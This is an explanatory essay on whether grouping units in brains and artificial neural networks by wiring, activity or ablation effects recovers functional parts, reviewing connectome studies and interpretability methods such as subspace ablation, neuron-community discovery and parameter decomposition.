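Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) began to map these signals in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, using gene activity to work out which neurons could signal to which through neuropeptides and monoamines, another group of chemicals. The monoamine network is star-shaped, with a few hubs that broadcast to many neurons. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) describes a much denser peptide network, whose core contains three communities of neurons with similar incoming connections. Clustering the worm's neurons could therefore give very different groups depending on which of these networks is used.

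The atlas of measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. So in the worm, a causal measure of function and a correlational one agree with each other more than either agrees with the map of synapses. But some kinds of structure are informative about function. Most types of neuron come as a left and right pair with similar wiring, and these pairs were eight times as likely to have a functional connection as random pairs.

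Wiring diagrams have been more useful in the fruit fly. Researchers modelled part of its visual system by keeping the known connections fixed and training the unknown connection strengths on motion detection. Many of the model's neurons then responded much as the fly's own neurons do. The wiring and the task together narrowed down the possible responses considerably, though the wiring alone did not determine them.

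The MICrONS project recorded the responses of neurons in the mouse visual cortex and then traced the synapses in the same tissue. Its 2025 results show that neurons with similar responses are connected more often than others. This link between wiring and function need not make the two groupings match. Suppose there are ten equal groups of similar neurons, and each neuron connects to 10 per cent of the neurons in its own group and 5 per cent of those in every other group. Similar neurons are then twice as likely to be connected, but about 82 per cent of all connections are between groups, because there are nine times as many neurons outside each group as inside it. A clustering algorithm might not find such groups from the connections alone.

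### What carries over to artificial networks

Some causes of the gap in brains are general properties of networks, while others come from biology or from the limits of measurement.

| Cause in brains | In an artificial network |
|---|---|
| Indirect paths and shared input | Also present |
| Activity that changes with the state of the brain | Activity changes with the inputs |
| Missed or false connections | Absent, because every weight is known |
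| Unknown direction and sign | Known, but many weight graphs discard the sign |
| Chemical signals outside synapses | Absent, if the graph includes every path |
| Nearby parts both connected and correlated | Usually absent, because units have no position |

The simulation by Honey and colleagues is probably the most useful brain result for studying artificial networks, because its connections were known exactly and its recordings had no noise, as in an artificial network. Better data would therefore not remove the difficulty of inferring connections from correlations. The drift in the simulation's correlations is less of a problem, since researchers can reduce this kind of sampling error in an artificial network by using more inputs.

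The worm results apply less directly to trained networks. A trained network has no neuropeptides, and its units exchange signals only through operations that its designers specified. A weight graph can still omit some of those operations. For example, a graph of attention heads that ignores the feed-forward layers between them is missing a route for signals, much as a map of synapses is. In a trained network, however, the researcher can add the missing route to the graph.

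The correlation between structure and function is 0.36 across small brain regions and −0.03 for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. It is risky to conclude that activity follows wiring more closely in brains, because the brain figure depends partly on physical distance. Neighbouring regions raise it, and attention heads have no such neighbours. The brain figure also describes the averaged activity of huge populations of neurons, and the GPT-2 figure leaves out pairs of heads in the same layer. Networks trained with a penalty on long connections, like those of Soligo and colleagues, would be a closer comparison.

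Cutting the corpus callosum surgically is like removing connections from a trained network and testing it immediately, while being born without a callosum is like training a network that never had those connections. The two gave very different results in brains, so cutting a connection in a trained network may be weak evidence about whether a network trained without it would develop the same functional groups.

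## Choosing what to treat as a unit when explaining a network

Anyone who wants to explain how a trained network works has to decide which parts to describe, and clustering by weights, by responses and by effects can suggest different ones. We can set the problem out as an argument with three premises:

1. An explanation needs parts that people can study separately.
2. A grouping supplies such parts only if it reflects how the network computes.
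3. Different ways of grouping units give different parts.

If all three premises are true, nobody can assume that any particular clustering gives the parts an explanation needs. Some clustering may still be the right one, but someone has to show that it is. However, each premise holds only with qualifications.

### Testing the premises

Researchers who reverse-engineer networks usually assume they need to split them into separate parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) calls it an important first step to split a network into mechanisms that we can study "in relative isolation". Splitting helps because nobody can follow millions of weights at once, but a person can follow a few parts if each depends little on the inner details of the others.

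An explanation of how a network produces its behaviour has to refer to parts, but some other useful descriptions don't. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend that researchers who study networks adopt the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system does, what steps and representations it uses, and which physical components carry them out. A description at the first level can leave out the parts. For example, we can explain a cash register's totals by saying that it adds, without opening it.

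In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, because otherwise it couldn't be divided into separate functional units. That assumption seems safe for a language model, which has to handle a wide range of text, but less safe for a small network that does one task.

It is harder to say what it means for a grouping to reflect how the network computes. Matching the network's outputs is not enough. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate set of weights for every input, which gives the correct output for that input alone. Together the sets would reproduce the network's behaviour on those inputs, but they would be a lookup table with no relation to how the network itself works.

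More than one grouping can also reflect the computation. In the first four-unit network, the response partition gives a double dissociation between the two inputs, and the effect partition gives one between the two outputs. Both partitions are correct, although each splits the groups made by the other.

The last premise requires groupings that cut across each other, since two groupings don't conflict if one only divides the other's groups more finely. In the digit networks, the response-based and effect-based partitions grouped the units differently, and each fitted the similarities behind the other poorly, even after allowing for chance variation in the search. The premise is less secure for groupings by weights and by function, because most studies compare only the quality of the groups. It is still secure enough for the conclusion, which requires only that the groupings sometimes conflict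 and that nobody knows in advance when.

### Different groupings for different questions

The four-unit network supports one reply to the argument, which is that the groupings don't conflict because they are useful for different questions. A researcher should group the units by response to learn where information about $x_1$ goes, and by effect to learn what produces $y_1$.

Marr's levels don't separate questions about what units respond to from questions about what effect they have. When He and colleagues apply the levels to deception in AI systems, they ask whether particular parts of the system represent the truth and what role individual units play. Both questions are about implementation, but the first is closer to grouping by response and the second to grouping by effect. A researcher therefore has to specify more than the level.

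I think this reply is correct as far as it goes, but it doesn't remove the need for evidence.

Errors arise when someone uses a group found by one method to answer a question that requires another. For example, they might find neurons that respond to a topic and conclude that the network depends on them for that topic.

### Do only effects count?

A stricter reply is that only causal effects matter, so researchers should ignore the other groupings. The best evidence for it comes from recurrent networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. Each network received noisy signals about motion and colour, along with a cue indicating which to report. The researchers found the direction in the network's activity (a weighted combination of its 256 units) that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and did the same for colour. The two directions accounted for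 77 and 76 per cent of the variation in signal strength. Yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network didn't depend on that direction to use the information.

This is a good reason not to infer effects from responses, but knowing the effects isn't enough for an explanation. In the four-unit network, ablation shows that $y_1$ depends on units 1 and 3, but not that one of them supplies $x_1$ and the other $x_2$. To explain how the output arises, we also need to know what the units respond to and how they connect.

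### Are single neurons the wrong things to group?

All the groupings so far assign whole units to groups, which may be the mistake. In the earlier example, one unit carries $x_1 + x_2$, another carries $x_1 - x_2$, and the next layer recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$. Ablating either unit damages both outputs, so no grouping of the units separates $x_1$ from $x_2$. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one axis carries $x_1$ and the other carries $x_2$, and we can remove either without affecting the other.

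The study of motion and colour looks for such hidden divisions. It multiplies the list of activations $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divides the result into coordinates for function A, coordinates for function B, and a remainder. It allows three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last:

- **Unit level:** $Q$ only reorders the units, so each part is a set of units.
- **Orthogonal level:** $Q$ rotates the axes, so each part is a set of directions, called a subspace, at right angles to the other parts.
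- **Linear level:** $Q$ can be any invertible matrix, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space, so the parts need not be at right angles.

For the recurrent networks, the researchers trained $Q$ so that a simple readout could do task A from A's coordinates and task B from B's. They then ran the network, set one part's coordinates to zero at every time step, converted the result back into unit activations and measured accuracy. If $s_A$ is the accuracy lost on task A when they remove A's part, and $c_A$ is the accuracy lost on task B by the same removal, the double-dissociation index is

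$$\text{DDI} = \max\left(\min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B),\; 0\right)$$

In the motion and colour networks, accuracy was 87.2 per cent on both tasks before any removal. Removing the motion part of a linear division reduced accuracy to 50.8 per cent on motion and 83.6 per cent on colour. Removing the colour part reduced it to 84.6 per cent on motion and 55.8 per cent on colour. Subtracting the larger side effect (3.6 points) from the smaller intended loss (31.4 points) gives an index of about 0.28. Because guessing between two possible answers gives 50 per cent accuracy, even a perfect separation would have an index of only about 0.37.

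The main comparison used networks trained on 11 tasks, modelled on the earlier experiment, which used 20 tasks. In one task the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and others used tanh, which levels off at both ends.

| Division | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
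| Units, ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better assignment of the tanh units raised their index only to 0.08. The highest score to expect is about 0.8, because a random response counts as correct one time in five. Grouping units would therefore suggest that the tanh networks have no separate parts for these tasks, although a rotation reveals a partial separation. In the softplus networks, the linear map scored slightly below the rotation even though every rotation is also a linear map, so the training evidently doesn't always find the best division.

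#### Do the task labels create the parts?

Because the researchers used the tasks to find the directions, a flexible enough matrix might produce a division that the network doesn't use. Several controls showed that flexibility alone doesn't produce the result. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, the best linear index was 0.05. In the motion and colour networks, random matrices that stretched the space as unevenly as the trained ones averaged 0.0009, and matrices trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the real answers.

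But a linear map can separate two outputs even when the same unit feeds both. Suppose $y_1 = h_1$ and $y_2 = h_1 + h_2$, with $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 5$, so the outputs are 3 and 8. Take $h_1$ and $h_1 + h_2$ as the new coordinates and set the first to zero. Converting back gives $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 8$, so the outputs are 0 and 8. This seems to remove one function without affecting the other, but only because the procedure adds unit 1's activation to unit 2. With a rotation, the only way to remove the first output is to set unit 1 to zero, and the second output then falls to 5.

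The recurrent networks are a harder test than this example, because both tasks use the same output units and each removal affects all the later steps. Still, the tanh networks' score of 0.37 after rotation is stronger evidence of separate parts than their 0.47 after a linear map. In the motion and colour networks, rotations scored close to zero, so the evidence depends entirely on linear maps. Removing the remainder, which belongs to neither task, lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87 to about 72 per cent, so the two parts don't contain the whole computation.

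The labels determine which division the procedure looks for. The results show that a researcher can disrupt one chosen task while largely sparing another, which is useful, but a different pair of tasks might give directions that don't line up with these. To argue that the network itself uses the division, the researcher would want to find it without labels or show that later weights read the two subspaces separately.

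The evidence from vision and language models is weaker. The paper's abstract reports that content separates from style, and syntax from meaning, under ablation, but the experiments compare which images or sentences lie close together in each subspace. In one vision transformer, an image's nearest neighbours shared its style 16 times as often in the style subspace as in the content subspace after a linear map, 7 times as often after a rotation, and only 1.1 times as often when the parts were sets of units. These comparisons show that the information is separable, but as the motion direction showed, a network need not depend on information where an experimenter finds it.

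### Small communities of neurons

Single neurons can be a suitable choice. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* looks for groups of feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B without using preselected tasks.

1. For each of ten million prompts, it estimates every neuron's influence on the most likely next token by multiplying the neuron's activation by the derivative of the token's log probability. It keeps the five most influential neurons in each layer.
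2. It links two neurons if they appear together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. It clusters this graph with Leiden, a successor to the Louvain algorithm, at six levels of detail, and keeps groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. It tests the groups by ablation on another ten million prompts.

The tests use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much an ablation changes the model's predictions. The divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A group is necessary for a prompt if removing it gives a divergence of at least 0.7. It is sufficient in a set of layers if removing the other feed-forward neurons in those layers gives a divergence of at most 0.2. The sufficiency test leaves in place a few neurons that are influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. Another test checks that the set of layers matters at all for the prompt.

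One group contains six neurons, each in a different layer, that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four of the generally influential neurons, while removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, gave 0.053. The method found thousands of other groups, and most of those the researchers inspected had similarly consistent effects.

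The six neurons also show why ablating one neuron at a time can mislead. On 100 prompts where the group passed the tests, and with the other neurons in those layers removed, the average divergence was 0.06 with all six present and 4.56 with none. Removing any one left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Clustering neurons by the effects of ablating each one alone would probably have put all six with neurons that do nothing. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

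#### Are the members connected?

The graph contains no weights, and the evidence for the groups comes from ablation, so the study doesn't show whether the members of a group are strongly connected. Neurons in earlier layers affect later ones through the residual stream. To measure a direct link between two neurons, we could multiply the earlier neuron's outgoing weights by the later neuron's incoming weights, add up the products, and compare the total with totals for random pairs from the same layers.

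Because the six "an" neurons are redundant, we might expect only weak connections between them. If each one independently raises the probability of words that begin with a vowel, they need similar outgoing weights but no connections to one another. Clustering by similar weights might then find the group when clustering by strong connections would not. Neurons that carry out successive steps should show the opposite pattern, with strong connections to one another but different outgoing weights.

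#### How much the groups explain

At least one group passed all the tests in at least one layer for 10.3 per cent of the test prompts, in at least four layers for 8.7 per cent, and in at least twelve for 3.3 per cent. When the researchers shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, about 3 per cent of prompts still passed, partly because the procedure tries many groups and combinations of layers. So the groups are real, but they explain only some layers' contribution to about a tenth of predictions.

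Most of the groups also do fairly simple things. A language model classified 42 per cent of them as completing common phrases, 20 per cent as suppressing particular words, and 4 per cent as performing retrieval and computation. The method examines only the last token of each prompt, so it would miss computations that spread over several positions.

In a smaller comparison, groups made from each prompt's top neurons by activation alone covered at most 2.7 per cent of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. Groups made from the top neurons by estimated influence covered 9.9 per cent. The tests measure effects, so they favour neurons chosen for their effects, but the size of the gap suggests that strong activity is a poor guide to which neurons work together on a prediction.

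### Modules made from activity alone

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, rely entirely on activity. They divide the neurons of a Qwen2.5 model and a collection of texts into the same number of groups, and pair each group of neurons with a group of texts. The method moves neurons and texts between groups to raise the product of two quantities. One is the average activity of neurons on the texts paired with them. The other rewards balanced sizes:

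$$B = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|U_k|\,|S_k|}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of modules, and $|U_k|$ and $|S_k|$ are the numbers of neurons and texts in module $k$.

The balance score, $B$, makes a strong assumption that modules are similar in size. With 100 neurons and 100 texts, two modules of 50 neurons and 50 texts have a $B$ of 2,500. If one module has 90 of each and the other has 10, $B$ is only about 198. The uneven division would need nearly 13 times as much average activity to be chosen over the even one, so a function that depends on six neurons would be very unlikely to get its own module.

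When the largest model was divided into ten modules, a simple classifier could identify the type of text from the modules' average activity 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 73.4 per cent for the best of five other clustering methods. The improvement is small, and Yu and colleagues don't compare the modules with random groups. They call the modules "decoupled" because each is most active on its own texts. Their tests don't remove any modules, so they can't show whether the model could still write well without its programming module.

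### Dividing the weights by function

Defenders of clustering by weights argue that the weights are the mechanism and stay the same whatever dataset a researcher chooses. That is true of the weights but less true of a weight graph, which usually discards signs and can change when someone rescales a unit without changing what the network does. The weights are also one long list of numbers, with nothing to mark where one mechanism ends and another begins.

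Parameter decomposition divides this list into parts by what they do. It doesn't assign each weight to one part. Instead, the parts add up to the original weights. For the layer that computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, one such division is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first part reads only $x_1$ and writes to both units, and the second does the same for $x_2$. When $x_2$ is zero, we can remove the second part without changing anything. This division separates two jobs that no grouping of the units could. But if neither input is ever zero, the network needs both parts every time, and this test gives no reason to prefer this division to many others. Parameter decomposition therefore lacks the independence from data that made the weights attractive.

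Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach on toy models. They looked for parts that add up to the network's weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reduced the memory this takes by using smaller parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

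They divide each weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. If $g$ is a piece's importance, the method multiplies the piece by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays, while one with an importance of 0 can stay, shrink or disappear. During training, the method searches for the values of $r$ that do the most damage and adjusts the pieces and importances to limit it. This guards against pieces that cancel each other. Removing both might change nothing, but removing one would reveal that the network was using them.

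About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 had some importance at each token. In the attention layers, pieces typically spanned several heads, which suggests that a single head is often the wrong unit too.

The division is far from exact. Keeping only the pieces with some importance raised the model's prediction error to about where it had been 12 per cent of the way through training. Searching for harmful ways to remove supposedly unimportant pieces gave a divergence of 0.83 with 20 steps but 40.2 with 320, so some combinations of these pieces matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that protection against such searches needn't be complete, but they leave open how much is enough.

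The pieces can still support specific predictions. After the text "< u , v", the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Two pieces seemed to promote the bracket. Removing one lowered the probability to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. But a graph of 14 pieces that predicted the bracket correctly failed completely when the search could partly restore the pieces outside it, so the graph left out much of the computation. These graphs also show how strongly one piece influences another, but not what function connects them.

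A mechanism may need pieces from several matrices, so the pieces still have to be grouped at the end. Bushnaq and colleagues cluster pieces that tend to be important at the same token, which can miss mechanisms whose steps happen at different tokens. They rarely used these clusters because most individual pieces were already interpretable.

### Matching the grouping to the purpose

| Purpose | Where to start | What to check |
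|---|---|---|
| Screening a network for groups worth studying | Weights or responses | Random groups of the same size from the same layers, and repeated clustering |
| Predicting what a removal will damage | Effects, including joint ablations | New inputs, and tasks that the removal should spare |
| Tracing a computation | Directions or parts of the weights, along with what they respond to and affect | Whether changing one step changes the next as predicted |

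Groups used for screening have to meet the lowest standard, because a poor group wastes only the time spent looking at it. Clustering by weights is convenient when there is no suitable data, and clustering by responses shows which inputs to look at. Neither method can safely rule anything out, because a function may be missing from the groups if it depends on very few neurons or lies along directions that combine many.

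Tests meant to predict the effect of removing units should use the same kind of removal. The six "an" neurons show why someone who plans to delete a whole group shouldn't just add up the effects of deleting each member. Setting activations to zero can also give different results from setting them to their average, so a prediction that holds for both is more trustworthy. The tests should cover the tasks that the removal is expected to leave intact as thoroughly as the one it is expected to disrupt.

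Tracing a computation is the most demanding goal, because a group can be necessary and sufficient for a behaviour even when we don't know how its units interact. In the "an" group, one could change the activation of the neuron in layer 5 and see whether the neuron in layer 14 changes by roughly the amount expected from the weights between them. If it doesn't change, the two neurons probably contribute separately, and an explanation in which one passes its result to the other would be wrong.
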